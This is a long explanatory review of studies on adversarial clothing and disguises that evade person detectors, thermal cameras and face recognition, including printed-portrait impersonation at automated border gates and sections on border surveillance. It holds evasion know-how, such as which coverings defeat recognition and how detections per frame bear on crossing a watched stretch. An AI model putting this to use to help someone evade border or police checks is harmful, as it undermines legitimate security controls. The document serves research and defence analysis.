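Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern*, designed an outfit to evade systems that use a visible and a thermal camera together. Some areas carry a printed pattern and others a material that looks cold to the thermal camera, with the layout chosen by computer. Five volunteers, in groups of two to four with some in control clothing, were filmed indoors and outdoors, from morning to nightfall, at distances of 2 to 15 metres and from every angle. The team took 5,220 pairs of images from 116 videos, which makes this the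 most thorough of the worn tests.

In the real videos, the outfit hid its wearer from the five detectors in 71.0% of cases on average, with a range of 61.2% to 79.2%. The average in rendered images was 99.6%. The detectors missed people in ordinary clothes less than half a percent of the time in rendered images, but between 9.4% and 19.6% of the time in the real videos, perhaps partly because people in groups block each other from view. Clothes with a random pattern did no better than ordinary ones. None of the eight defences tested brought the outfit's success rate below 70%.

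The same paper has the most instructive results on transfer, all from rendered images. The team computed a separate pattern for each of three detectors that combine the two cameras in different ways, then tried these patterns on a pair of independent YOLOv11 detectors, one for each camera. The success rates were 1.0%, 0.4% and 0.8%. In the other direction, the pattern computed for YOLOv11 had success rates between 38% and 87% on the other detectors. Success on an unknown model can thus be high or close to zero, and a pattern may transfer well in one direction but not the other. A pattern computed on all four types together did much better, with success rates of 76% to 99% on four detectors that the team had kept out of the calculation. This suggests that an attacker who prepares for many designs has a fair chance against an unfamiliar one, at least in simulation.

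*Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) addresses another weakness of these patterns, which is that people notice them. It describes a T-shirt that looks plain black until the wearer switches on a heater. Within 50 seconds, a coloured pattern appears for visible-light cameras and a warm one for thermal cameras.

Long and colleagues report a success rate above 80% in their abstract, but they present their tests on people wearing the shirt as example scenes from a lift, a shopping mall and a street, and don't give the number of wearers or frames. Their tabulated figures come from patches pasted into existing photos. The patches hid people from four thermal detectors in 80% to 89% of cases on one dataset, but from visible-light detectors in only 38% to 54% on another. The visible pattern stopped working reliably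 beyond 30 metres, where it became too small and blurred, and the shirt worked only within about 35 degrees of the camera's line of sight. The shirt is considerably less convincing than the full outfits as a way of hiding from an ordinary camera.

### Four figures that measure different things

It is tempting to rank these garments by their headline figures. The papers count success in ways that make this a mistake.

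| Garment | What counts as success | Headline figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outfit tested on nine defences | No person box with confidence above 0.5 overlaps the wearer enough | 96.1%; at least 64.8% with a defence | Two wearers, one detector |
| Visible-thermal outfit | The same, with a confidence threshold of 0.6 | 71.0% | Five wearers, five detectors |
| Tile camouflage | The detector misses the person | 86.2% | Average over several detectors, apparently in rendered images |
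| Heat-activated T-shirt | Fall in the number of people detected, at a threshold of 0.5 | Above 80% | Worn, in example scenes |

A confidence threshold of 0.6 makes hiding easier than one of 0.5. If the detector gives a wearer a confidence of 0.55, Zhu's team counts the clothing as a success, while Zhang's team counts it as a failure.

The starting point differs too. Long's team compares the number of people detected with and without the pattern, so people whom the detector would have missed anyway do not count. The other three teams include them. Zhu's figures allow a rough conversion. The detectors found 85.8% of people in ordinary clothes and 29.0% of those in the outfit, so by Long's definition the success rate would be

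(85.8 − 29.0) / 85.8 ≈ 66%

instead of 71%. The difference is modest here, but as the distance table showed, it becomes large when people are small in the picture.

Wang and colleagues had people wear the tile camouflage, but do not say how many. They report success above 90% at most angles. The 86.2% in their abstract is an average over detectors, and the paper's comparisons between detectors all use rendered images.

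### A shirt made with Berlin's cameras in mind

*Digital Camouflage* (Weckert, 2026) presents a shirt with an abstract pattern as a protest against police cameras at Kottbusser Tor, a busy square in Berlin. The artist, Simon Weckert, made the pattern with open-source code from an earlier research project and tested it against YOLO. *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras* (Koebler, 2026) describes a demonstration in which a screen showed a green box marked "PERSON" around Koebler. The box vanished when Koebler held the shirt up in front of the camera and came back when Koebler lowered it.

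The demonstration shows that the pattern can work on that detector. A shirt held up to a camera is flat, close and facing the right way, which are the best conditions for a pattern. Weckert also shows the shirt being worn, but gives no success rate and warns that results depend on the model, distance, angle and light.

The shirt's effect on Berlin's cameras is unknown. The city changed its police law in December 2025 to allow software that recognises patterns of behaviour at crime hotspots, according to *Beantwortung der Berichtsbitte aus der 91. Sitzung des Hauptausschusses vom 19.11.2025* (2026), a report by the Senatsverwaltung für Inneres und Sport, Berlin's interior department. Polizei Berlin's award notice, *PolBln 057_26 KI-Videoschutz kbO EU* (2026), names the IT company adesso SE as the winner of a €2.36 million contract, but does not name the detection software. Weckert told Koebler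 in September that nobody outside knew which technology the cameras used, so he could not promise the shirt would work on them. Continuous monitoring with 30 cameras began in late October, according to Schwarzbeck's *Kreisverkehr der Kontrolle* (2026).

According to *Was man zum Verhaltensscanner in Berlin wissen sollte* (Schwarzbeck, 2026), an overview for the news site netzpolitik.org, the Berlin software lays a kind of stick figure over each person and compares the pose and movement with its training data. It also takes the rest of the image into account. Of the two broad types of program that produce stick figures, one first runs a person detector, which draws a box around each person, and then looks for joints inside each box. A shirt that stopped the detector from drawing the box would therefore prevent the stick figure too. The other type searches the whole image for elbows and knees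 and then connects them. A pattern computed to suppress boxes might not affect these programs.

Even if Berlin does use a version of YOLO, it might not be the version the pattern was designed for. In Wang's renderings, a pattern computed for YOLOv8 had a success rate of 75.8% on YOLOv5 and 63.2% on the newer YOLO26. Weckert plans a new pattern for each new version of YOLO, which is sensible given these figures.

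Weckert objects that cities are deploying systems that outsiders cannot test. The objection is fair, because residents cannot find out how often the software errs, whether or not people wear adversarial clothing. But Zhang's results also show that secrecy helps the police, since adversarial training held a pattern's success rate to 5.5% when its designers had not planned for that defence. Publishing error rates while keeping the model confidential would address much of Weckert's objection and preserve some of the benefit of secrecy.

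### At the crossing and between crossings

These garments are of little use at a border crossing, because they leave the head uncovered and passport gates and watchlist cameras detect faces with a separate model from the person detector. If an operator has set a watchlist camera to look for faces only inside the boxes drawn by a person detector, the camera would also miss the face of anyone the garment hides, but the operator could easily change that setting.

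An officer at the crossing can still see the wearer. Weckert describes the shirt's wearer as "present to every human eye, absent to the model". A full suit of blurred colours is more likely to attract an officer's attention than to escape it. The tile camouflage and the black T-shirt are attempts to solve this problem, though a traveller in head-to-toe camouflage would still stand out in an arrivals hall.

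On the land between crossings, by contrast, a camera on a fence or tower may film an empty stretch for days, and nobody can stare at dozens of such pictures without a break. Operators can use a person detector to decide which picture a guard should look at. If the detector misses someone, the guard may miss them too, because the guard is looking at another screen. Berlin's system works in the same way, with a monitor that comes on when the software raises an alert. Person detectors can also count people in a queue or pick out figures for software that flags unusual behaviour, and both uses leave out anyone the detector misses.

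It is hard to say how much a garment would help someone crossing such a stretch, because success rates refer to single images and a camera takes many. In Zhang's test the undefended detector still found the wearer in about 4% of frames. If frames were independent, the rule of three would give a 95% chance of at least one detection after about 75 frames (3 divided by 0.04), or less than eight seconds at ten frames a second. Real frames are not independent, however. A wearer who walks straight towards the camera may stay hidden for much longer, and one who crosses its view side-on would probably be found sooner. An operator who requires several detections in a row, to avoid alarms about foxes, also makes an alarm about the wearer less likely.

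The operator could also lower the detector's confidence threshold, which would catch some wearers but send out more patrols for false alarms, such as bushes. Running a second detector of a different design alongside the first might catch more, since some patterns transferred badly to YOLOv11. But if either detector can raise the alarm, the guards get the false alarms of both, up to twice as many if the two are equally prone to them. Radar and ground sensors, where a site has them, do not respond to printed colours.

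Soldiers may have more use for such clothing than travellers or protesters do. Long's and Wang's teams both include researchers from the Chinese Academy of Military Science, and a soldier near a guarded line has good reason to worry about cameras that can watch continuously.

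## A face printed on a T-shirt at an automated border gate

A T-shirt can also mislead face recognition without any computed pattern, by showing the camera a second face. If an automated gate compares the printed face with the passport photo and ignores the wearer's own, it may open for someone using another person's passport. Ibsen, Rathgeb and colleagues at Darmstadt University of Applied Sciences and Idiap, a Swiss research institute, tested such shirts in *Attacking Face Recognition with T-shirts* (2023). In 2026, some of the Darmstadt researchers proposed a defence. Of the clothing experiments, these two come closest to what a passport gate does, although neither team tested the shirts at a gate.

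The attacker wears a shirt printed with an ordinary portrait of the person they want to impersonate. This is much simpler than using printed glasses, whose pattern had to be calculated on a particular model to push the wearer's template towards the target's. The attacker needs to know nothing about the software, and the problem of transferring the attack between models hardly arises. At a passport gate, however, the attacker would also need the target's passport.

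### One hundred portraits

The team used 100 computer-generated faces of people who don't exist, chosen to cover both sexes and a range of ages and skin tones. Eight people wore the shirts in front of a white wall in a bright room, and at least two people wore each shirt. A camera recorded them from head to waist in eight scenarios, which varied the pose, how the fabric lay and how much of the wearer's own face was visible. The 201 combinations of shirt and wearer, each recorded in all eight scenarios, produced 1,608 attack presentations.

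Three open-source face detectors found the printed face in over 99% of photos on average, in every scenario. This is not very surprising, since face detectors work on flat images, where printed and real faces look much alike. When the wearers stood facing the camera, all three detectors also found the real face every time, with about the same confidence. The software then has two candidate faces, and the confidence values do not distinguish the traveller's face from the printed one.

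The success of the attack depends on which face the system goes on to process. For one attempt at a gate,

chance of success = P(gate processes the printed face) × P(that face matches) × P(nobody and nothing raises an alarm)

where each probability assumes that the previous steps have gone the attacker's way. The 2023 study measured the second factor thoroughly and part of the third. It has no figure for the first, which depends on how a gate chooses between faces. In one of the eight scenarios the detectors missed the wearer's real face in most photos, so the first factor is not always zero. In each of the other seven they found it in over 96% of photos on average. Ibsen and colleagues add that a system that finds two faces may take another picture or call an officer, which would make the attack harder.

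### Why better software does not help

To measure the second factor, the team cropped the printed faces out of the photos and gave them directly to two recognition systems, the open-source ArcFace and a commercial product. They set each system's threshold to a false match rate of 0.1%, the highest rate that Frontex (2015), the EU's border agency, allows in its *Best Practice Technical Guidelines for Automated Border Control (ABC) Systems*. The table gives the share of printed faces that the systems accepted as the target.

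| Reference photo | ArcFace | Commercial system |
|---|---|---|
| The same picture as on the shirt | 98.9% | 99.6% |
| Another picture of the same face | 92.7% | 96.7% |

The first row applies to an attacker who has a copy of the photo stored in the passport. The second row is less certain, because the other pictures were computer-generated variations in age, expression, angle and lighting. Real photos taken years apart may differ in other ways.

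Neither row accounts for which face a gate would process. The 99% figure therefore doesn't measure the share of people in such shirts who would get through a gate, which could be far lower.

Tightening the threshold barely hinders this attack. Moving from a false match rate of 1% to 0.1% lowered the acceptance of printed faces by at most five percentage points. The portrait shows the right person, so a threshold high enough to reject it would probably also reject many rightful passport owners.

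The commercial system accepted more of the printed faces than ArcFace did. Ibsen and colleagues see the same tendency in earlier studies of photos on paper and screens, where systems that recognised honest users better were also easier to deceive. Face paint, by contrast, had the least effect on the strongest recent models. The difference makes sense because paint disrupts face recognition, whereas a printed portrait depends on it. A gate therefore needs another way to detect that the face is on a shirt.

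### Checks that look only at the face

Presentation attack detection normally examines the same cropped face as the recognition software. The 2023 study tested five methods of this kind, one in two versions, on 1,604 of the attack photos and 728 photos of genuine faces. None of the methods had been trained on printed shirts. The equal error rate is the error rate at the setting where the share of shirts missed equals the share of genuine faces wrongly flagged. The last column gives the results when each method is set to miss only 5% of the shirts.

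| Method | Equal error rate | Genuine faces flagged if 5% of shirts get through |
|---|---|---|
| Two-channel network, colour and depth | 26.1% | 62.8% |
| The same network, colour only | 24.2% | 63.3% |
| Vision transformer, colour only | 25.8% | 72.3% |
| Anomaly detection, colour only | 21.7% | 42.7% |
| Spread of depth values | 16.3% | 33.5% |
| The previous two combined | 12.5% | 18.5% |

If set to catch 95% of the shirts, even the best method would wrongly flag almost one in five honest travellers, which is too many for any airport to handle at its gates.

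The first three rows are for networks trained on ten other kinds of attack, including paper prints, screens, masks and wigs. That training transferred poorly to printed T-shirts. The anomaly detector, trained only on genuine faces, did somewhat better, but it still had difficulty because a good printed portrait looks much like a real face.

Depth data was of limited use. The simplest method measured the distance to the camera at 468 points on the face and calculated how widely the distances varied. A sheet of paper held flat would show hardly any variation, but a shirt creases and follows the wearer's body, so a face printed on it also varies in depth. Adding depth did not improve the two-channel network. The team suspects that differences in recording, such as the distance between camera and person, made the depth images unlike those in the training data.

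The 12.5% figure is also slightly optimistic. Before combining the two scores, the team put them on a common scale using the lowest and highest values in the test data. A gate operator would have to fix the scale in advance.

All these methods work on a cropped image, without the collar, the shoulders and the real head that would show anyone at once that the face was on somebody's chest. As the team points out, the cropped face looks much like a photo on paper.

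### Comparing the face with the body

The check proposed in 2026 uses that clue. In a 2022 preprint of the first study, Ibsen and colleagues had already suggested learning the position of the face relative to the shoulders. They left this out of their tests because most existing methods consider only the face, so the comparison would have been unfair.

The method, which they call a spatial consistency check, runs a face detector and a person detector on the uncropped image. The software then takes the face box that sits lowest in the picture and the person box that reaches highest, and calculates

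score = vertical distance from the top of the person box to the top of the lowest face box

on a normalised scale. An ordinary traveller's face begins just below the top of the head, so the score is small. A face printed on the chest begins much further down and produces a high score. If the score exceeds a threshold, the software reports an attack.

The check has to compare the face's position with the traveller's own body, because a gate cannot ignore all faces below a fixed height. Frontex requires cameras to capture people across a height range of at least 140 to 200 centimetres, and a tall traveller's chest can be level with a short traveller's face. Because the check uses the lowest face, it works even if the software has not found the wearer's real one.

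Ibsen and colleagues report that the check separated attacks from genuine presentations without error on their photos, with the best thresholds at around 0.3 to 0.4.

The check does not cover a photo or mask held over the real face, because the printed face is then in the normal position, so Ibsen and colleagues propose running the older methods as well. They also assume that only one person is in the picture. If either detector finds nothing, the check produces no score, and the gate needs a rule for that case. The safe choice is to call an officer, particularly since some patterned clothes can hide people from person detectors.

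### Nineteen people and their clothes

The test included 152 genuine presentations. By the rule of three, zero false alarms in 152 independent trials is compatible with an actual false alarm rate of up to about 2%. At an airport where 10,000 people a day use the gates, that would mean up to about 200 unnecessary alarms a day.

Even 2% is optimistic. The 152 presentations came from 19 people in eight scenarios each, and someone whose hair, hat or posture confuses the detectors in one scenario may well confuse them in others. If each person counts as a single trial, the limit rises to about 15%. The team also chose the best thresholds using the same photos on which they report the result, whereas the rule of three assumes the threshold was fixed beforehand.

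The attack data have a similar weakness, as the 1,608 photos show only eight wearers. There is still good reason to trust the result more than that sample alone would justify, because the check depends on where the printed face is, and everyone's chest is below their head. Which portrait is printed makes little difference as long as the face detector finds it.

False alarms are harder to predict, because travellers' clothes vary far more than their anatomy. The most important innocent case is a traveller whose T-shirt happens to show a face, such as a singer's or a grandchild's. This traveller is not making a presentation attack, but the check would probably flag the shirt even with the traveller's own face in full view, because it always uses the lowest face.

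The 2026 paper does not describe what the 19 genuine participants wore. Probably none of them wore a shirt with a clearly printed face, because it should have produced a high score and spoiled the perfect separation. The test therefore gives no evidence about the travellers most likely to trigger a false alarm.

Suppose, for illustration, that one traveller in 500 has a visible printed face and one in a million is attempting this attack. The check would then stop about 2,000 innocent people for every attacker. Ibsen and colleagues suggest that finding more than one face could count as a sign of an attack, but that rule would flag the same concert-goers.

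A gate could instead use the positions to select the face at the top of the body, compare it with the passport and ignore any others. The concert-goer would get through, while an attacker whose real face was visible would fail to match. The gate would need to call an officer only if it found no usable face where the head should be. Neither study tested this arrangement, but it would need only the two detectors that the check already uses.

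### What European guidance asks of gates

European authorities knew about fakes printed on fabric before the first of these studies appeared. *Biometrics for Public Sector Applications* (2018), guideline TR-03121 from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), lists "photographs printed on paper or textile" among the well-known fakes and requires a gate's attack detection to be able to detect all of them. Ibsen and colleagues also cite a 2021 Frontex guide and a 2023 draft of the BSI guideline as evidence that border authorities regard T-shirts as a possible means of attack.

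The older Frontex guidelines, from 2015, are less demanding. They recommend some form of fake detection but do not require it, and they let the operator choose between sensors, software and video surveillance. The face is the main check, and fingerprints are optional. If a gate also compared fingerprints, the wearer of a printed shirt would face a second check that the shirt could not affect.

Both Frontex and BSI recommend cropping the image to the face before the comparison. This is sensible for recognition, but it removes the information that the 2026 check needs. Both can be done if the check runs first, on the whole image. BSI's guideline allows for this, because it treats attack detection as a subsystem that is independent of the regular image capture and may have its own sensors.

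Cropping can also mislead the officer. Frontex recommends that the monitoring screen show both the passport photo and the live image used for the comparison. In a successful shirt attack, both pictures would show the passport's owner, since the live image would be a crop of the printed portrait. The officer would have to see the uncropped video or look at the traveller to notice anything wrong. Frontex makes a video feed optional, while BSI notes that officers typically also have video surveillance.

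BSI does not allow attack detection to stop the camera from taking pictures when it finds a possible attack. The system reports a score and can warn the officer, who should be able to make the final decision on whether an attack is taking place. An innocent traveller in a portrait shirt might therefore need only a glance from the officer. However, the 2018 guideline sets no limit on false alarms for faces, although it recommends keeping them under 2% for fingerprints. Without a limit on either kind of error, it is unclear what a manufacturer must achieve to "detect" printed fabric. BSI has since revised the guideline, and version 6.0, with a volume on border control, took effect in November 2023.

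How much an officer notices depends on how many gates they are watching. One operator typically monitors several, according to *Personal identification* (2018), a technical specification on detecting attacks at automated gates from CEN, the European standards committee. CEN concludes that attackers can use fakes of "only limited visual plausibility", though bulky objects or unusually long attempts may still attract attention. It recommends that gates withstand at least the attacks that need low or moderate technical means, a group that includes a printed T-shirt. CEN confirmed the specification in November 2022.

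CEN also advises publishing as little as possible about the attack detection and, ideally, keeping the gates off the open market. This gives attackers less opportunity to practise, but also makes it harder for independent researchers to test the gates. secunet, a German company, advertises gates with the latest attack detection and says that many European airports use them. Neither T-shirt study tested a product of this kind, so the poor results of the cropped-face methods may not apply to such products.

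A 2025 report by Europol, the EU's police agency, recommends that law enforcement agencies add up-to-date attack detection to their systems, including those for border security. According to Biometric Update's *Europol publishes guidance on preventing presentation attacks*, the report also notes that there is no unified system for reporting attacks on biometric systems and that agencies classify them in different ways. Europol wants a common coding scheme and international collection of data on real attacks. Two of the experts who contributed to the report, Christoph Busch and Sébastien Marcel, also co-authored the 2023 T-shirt study. Until such attack data exist, nobody can say how often travellers try printed shirts at gates, or whether stopping them justifies delaying the innocent people the same check would flag.

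## Disguises tested at a mock control gate, and the garments on sale

An attacker who wears a portrait on a T-shirt doesn't need to know how the software works, but does need someone else's passport. A person who only wants to avoid recognition may not need one. Petrelli and colleagues tested disguises that designers had invented without technical guidance, using a camera positioned as it would be at a passport gate. Several disguises defeated the software available at the time, and the most effective ones covered much of the face. Most clothes sold to defeat facial recognition leave the face uncovered, and there is far less evidence that they work.

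### From 120 ideas to seven disguises

In two hours, six product designers came up with 120 ideas in response to the question "if I did not want to be recognised, what would I do?" The researchers reduced these to 50, made mock-ups and tried them on themselves in spring 2021. They counted an idea as successful only if it defeated every combination of camera and software they had, and 19 did. According to the team, all the successful ideas hid the eyes and the bridge of the nose. Masks and false features that left this area visible failed, as did most of the make-up.

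The team developed seven disguises for volunteers to wear. Three were snoods (tubes of thin fabric pulled up over the face) printed with blobs, lines or crosses. The fourth was a pair of dusty safety goggles. The other three had lights: glasses that shone at the camera, a "halo hat" that lit the wearer's face in white, and a "rainbow hat" that lit it in moving colours. For comfort, the team gave the glasses and the rainbow hat milder lighting than had worked in the laboratory, and later called this a mistake.

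In a first trial, 14 white volunteers walked through a hall, along a corridor and up to the gate camera. At the gate, the software recognised everyone who wore no disguise. It did much worse in the hall and the corridor, where the cameras pointed down. The team ran the main experiment at the gate because avoiding recognition is hardest there.

The 39 participants in that experiment were 22 white people, 9 brown people from India and 8 black people from Nigeria, to use the study's categories. They walked up to the camera once without a disguise, once in each snood and the goggles, and twice in each disguise with lights, which were off the first time and on the second. The team ran the clips through six recognition models, each combined with three face detectors and three ways of measuring the distance between templates. That makes 54 configurations and

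39 people × 11 conditions × 54 configurations = 23,166 results

The total sounds impressive, but it still rests on 39 faces.

The software compared two frames from each second of video with a list containing one good photo of each participant, and the name matched most often in a clip counted as the result. The table gives the share of clips identified correctly under the best-performing configuration for each disguise and group.

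| Disguise | White (22) | Brown (9) | Black (8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 89% | 88% |
| Halo hat, off | 82% | 89% | 88% |
| Halo hat, on | 55% | 78% | 75% |
| Light glasses, off | 73% | 89% | 62% |
| Light glasses, on | 59% | 89% | 62% |
| Rainbow hat, off | 64% | 78% | 62% |
| Rainbow hat, on | 68% | 89% | 75% |
| Snood with crosses | 48% | 56% | 50% |
| Goggles | 40% | 44% | 43% |
| Snood with blobs | 33% | 33% | 25% |
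| Snood with lines | 18% | 33% | 25% |

Each person accounts for 11 percentage points in the brown group and 12.5 in the black group, so most of the differences between groups mean little. For example, without a disguise, the best configurations failed on one person in each of these two groups and on no one in the white group.

The table also makes the software look better than it was, because a real gate runs one configuration and can't switch to whichever suits the traveller's disguise. For white participants without a disguise, the best configuration scored 100%, but the tenth best scored only 73%.

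The figures also seem to leave out clips in which the software gave no name. The 33% for white people in the blobs snood comes from a configuration in which the software matched a face only six times across all their clips. It therefore named at most two of the 22 correctly, or about 9%. Someone who wants to avoid recognition succeeds when the software gives no name, so the snoods probably worked better than the table suggests.

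The team used only open-source software so that images of the participants' faces never left the team's computers. They consider the set-up realistic, partly because a UK police test of commercial software found a similar accuracy of 89%, but that software searched lists of 1,000 and 10,000 people. The mock gate also had no presentation attack detection. Its camera stood where a passport gate's would, but the software searched a list instead of checking one claimed identity. The results therefore apply more to a watchlist camera at face height than to a passport gate, which would not let a traveller in a snood through.

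### Newer models and a longer list

In January 2024 the team ran the same clips through three newer models. The most successful was QMagFace, whose developers designed it to cope with poor images. The team then took one QMagFace configuration and added 3,000 strangers to the list. These are the results for white participants:

| Disguise | Best newer configuration, 39 on the list | One fixed configuration, 39 on the list | Same configuration, 3,000 strangers added |
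|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Snood with crosses | 95% | 95% | 68% |
| Snood with blobs | 90% | 71% | 30% |
| Snood with lines | 76% | 62% | 20% |
| Goggles | 68% | 50% | 24% |
| Halo hat, on | 45% | 32% | 24% |

Within a year or so the snoods had almost stopped working on the shorter list (first column), but on the longer list (last column) accuracy with two of them fell back to roughly the level of the older models. This is probably because a disguise moves the wearer's template away from their photo without bringing it close to anyone else's in particular. The wearer's own photo may still be the nearest when the list has only 38 other people, but when 3,000 more are added, some stranger's photo is often nearer. The extra names hardly affect accuracy for undisguised faces, which stay very close to their own photos.

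Goggles had the same effect on the other two groups. When the list grew, the software recognised one of the nine brown participants in goggles, down from six, and one of the eight black participants, down from three. Tests that use a short list will therefore tend to underestimate how well disguises work, at least against software that picks the nearest face.

When the team added four more photos of each participant to the list, taken from the clip in which that person wore no disguise, accuracy without a disguise fell by about 20%. This is hard to explain, because the software then had to recognise people in the same clips that had supplied the photos, so accuracy should have risen. The team suggests that the extra photos bring different people's entries closer together, but I would still expect an image's near-copy to be its closest match.

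 The oddity is a reason not to lean on the exact figures in either table.

### Covering the face or confusing the software

The designers knew nothing about the models, so nobody had computed the prints on the snoods to exploit a weakness. The prints might still have confused the software, or the fabric might simply have hidden the face. Comparing the printed snoods with a plain one would have distinguished between these explanations, but the experiment didn't include one.

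The team fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how much each disguise changes the odds of a correct name while allowing for gender and group. A coefficient of c multiplies the odds by e^c. The snood with lines had a coefficient of −3.00, so it cut the odds to about a twentieth of those for a bare face (e^−3 ≈ 0.05). The next table gives this multiplier for one older and one newer configuration, both with 39 people on the list.

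| Disguise | Older configuration | Newer configuration |
|---|---|---|
| Snood with crosses | 0.22 | 0.64 |
| Snood with blobs | 0.10 | 0.37 |
| Snood with lines | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Goggles | 0.24 | 0.25 |

The snoods differed only in their print, but the one with lines worked much better than the one with crosses. So the print mattered, though perhaps only because some prints hide more skin than others. The goggles, which had no pattern, worked about as well as the crosses against the older software and about as well as the lines against the newer software. The newer software performed far better than the older against printed fabric, but no better against goggles. Covering the eyes therefore seems to be the more dependable part of the disguise, while the print adds an effect that better software can partly undo.

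(These estimates are less certain than their published margins suggest. The p-value for the effect of the disguises is about 10^−173, which is smaller than 429 clips could produce. The team seems to have counted frames of the same person as separate trials.)

Participants also wore the light-up disguises switched off, as a control. Among white participants, the unlit glasses cut accuracy from 100% to 73%, and turning on the light lowered it further to 59%. The unlit rainbow hat cut accuracy to 64%, and turning on its coloured lights made no useful difference.

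Petrelli and colleagues conclude that an effective disguise doesn't require computing knowledge. That is true for this software, as long as the wearer covers the eyes. Their mask with a false nose and mouth failed, but Zolfi's mask, which had a computed pattern, covered the same part of the face and concealed 29 of 30 people from a different model. A computed pattern may therefore let the wearer leave more of the face uncovered, which matters if they have to walk past an officer.

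### A hat that depended on skin colour

The halo hat helped white wearers avoid recognition. The best older configurations recognised 18 of 22 white wearers with the hat's light off and 12 with it on, while the fixed newer configuration's recognition rate fell from 86% to 32%. Among black wearers, the best older configurations recognised seven of eight with the light off and six with it on, and the newer configuration recognised 75% either way.

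The team's explanation is that bright light washes out the nose and outline of a pale face but brings out the features of a dark one. This fits NIST's findings about lighting in ordinary photos. The team also writes that the light made black participants easier to recognise, but its accuracy figures don't support that, and eight people are hardly enough to settle it. The safer conclusion is that a disguise tested on one group may be useless to another.

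### One man, named about 950 times

When the software misidentified a white participant, it often matched them to the same man, a bearded participant from India. It did so 55 times in the one condition without a disguise and about 950 times across the ten disguised conditions. That is an average of about 95 times per disguised condition, or 1.7 times as many as without a disguise.

That is still a substantial increase, and he had done nothing to cause it. The team suspects that he has a "common face". But when they repeated the analysis with the newer models, the person wrongly named most often was a woman, also from India. Who gets wrongly named evidently depends on the software as well as the face, so an operator can't identify these people once and make a permanent exception for them.

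When a system checks faces against a watchlist, an error of this kind leads officers to stop the disguised passer-by, who may have covered their face against the cold. With other lists, it can harm the person the system wrongly names. A boarding gate can record the wrong passenger as having boarded, and a system that logs people's movements could place someone in a station they have never visited.

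With a stricter threshold, the system would return no name in many of these cases instead of a wrong one. This would protect the bearded man but also help anyone in a disguise who is trying to avoid recognition. The team wants a human to take responsibility for every identification. An officer on the spot can ask the person to lower the snood, but someone reviewing the footage a week later can see only the covered face.

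### From make-up to knitwear

Artists were designing against face recognition well before this experiment. In the 2010s the Berlin-based artist Adam Harvey created CV Dazzle, a set of hairstyles and make-up designs meant to stop software from finding a face. BusinessGhana's *How what you wear can help you avoid surveillance* recounts that Harvey then took the opposite approach with HyperFace, a textile print made with the design team Hyphen-Labs. The print has shapes resembling eyes, noses and mouths, and Statewatch's *Anti-surveillance clothing aims to hide wearers from facial recognition* describes its aim as overwhelming the software with thousands of false hits.

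Decoy faces may not hide the wearer, because software can process every face it finds, including the real one. At a gate that treats any extra face as a sign of attack, a HyperFace scarf could also set off an alarm, just as a concert T-shirt with a face printed on it could.

The best-known recent brand is Cap_able, an Italian company that sells garments with adversarial patterns. Cone Magazine's *Opacity Is a Right* explains that a camera might detect a giraffe or a teddy bear instead of a person. Biometric Update's *Designers take on facial recognition with adversarial fashion* reports that Cap_able claimed in 2023 that its clothes made wearers invisible to facial recognition, and that NtechLab, a recognition company with its own product to promote, replied that its software worked anyway.

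Cap_able tests its garments on YOLO, according to the Mozilla Foundation's *Antisurveillance Fashion Privacy Review*. YOLO does not identify faces, so success on it only weakly supports a claim about facial recognition.

Reports on the trend also often mention Vollebak, a British clothing brand. Its co-founder Nick Tidball has praised such clothing, but Vollebak does not currently make any, according to Ynetnews' *Can fashion beat facial recognition?*

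### Thirty-one million tests and one car

The most heavily promoted project of 2026 is noRecognition, by the American cybersecurity specialist Bill Swearingen. He says he has run 31.7 million tests to find patterns that disrupt recognition software, according to ICTjournal's *Comment des T-shirts à motifs peuvent tromper la reconnaissance faciale* (2026). The tests covered 11 open-source algorithms, and Begeek's *Le camouflage qui brouille les caméras de surveillance* (2026) calls the project still experimental. Its crowdfunding campaign reached its target in 12 hours and had raised more than $130,000 by the end of August, according to Shared Security Podcast's *Could a Pattern on Your Clothing Fool Facial Recognition?*

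The number of tests measures how hard Swearingen searched, not how often a shirt will work. Picking the best of many patterns also tends to exaggerate how good it is, because some of its success is luck. The remedy is to retest the chosen pattern on new footage and on models not used in the search, as Zhu's team did with four detectors.

In the first public demonstration, at the Def Con hacker conference in August, Swearingen and a video producer covered a small Toyota with a pattern and drove it past a commercial surveillance camera. "We proved it was effective," Swearingen said afterwards, according to TechSpot. But a car is large and rigid, unlike cloth on a walking person. One successful pass would also be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a success rate as low as 5%.

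Swearingen does not publish his most effective patterns online, to keep camera makers from developing countermeasures. Like the secrecy around detectors, this has a practical benefit but makes independent testing harder. He also can't keep a pattern secret once he sells it, because camera makers can buy the shirt.

In Startland News' *No Recognition* (2026), he states a fairly modest aim, a middle ground in which people still appear on video but are harder to identify or track. Other sellers promise more. On its shop page *Anti-Surveillance T-Shirts*, Adversarial Apparel advertises patterns that "disrupt facial recognition, body mapping, and AI object detection", without specifying in that sentence which systems or how often.

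### An outside test

The Mozilla Foundation's reviewer tested products from several makers against a popular home security camera that sends an alert when it detects a person. The camera sent no alert when the reviewer walked past in any of the garments from two of the makers. A pair of glasses designed to block or reflect infrared light did not prevent the alert, but stopped the reviewer's phone from recognising its owner.

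The garments failed against a second program, which detects people by their pose. This fits the doubts about whether Weckert's shirt would work in Berlin, where the police software also analyses poses. The test involved one wearer and one camera, and the review gives no success rates by distance or angle. The review is good evidence that some garments on sale can defeat some person detectors, but it includes no test of a watchlist search.

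### False assurance or open protest

The security expert Schneier (2026), in *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems*, worries that the clothing is "mostly security theater", which makes people feel safer without protecting them. He sees no reason to trust it without serious testing. He adds that even if a garment passes a test, a new version of the software could recognise people wearing it.

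The retests at the mock gate support his point about updates. For white participants in the snood with crosses, the best accuracy rose from 48% with the older models to 95% with the newer ones. Cap_able's founder, Rachele Didero, concedes in The New York Sun's *The Ugly Sweaters That Make You Invisible to Face Recognition Technology*, "It's not possible that our garments will be protective and efficient forever." The article gives a price of $450 for a sweater.

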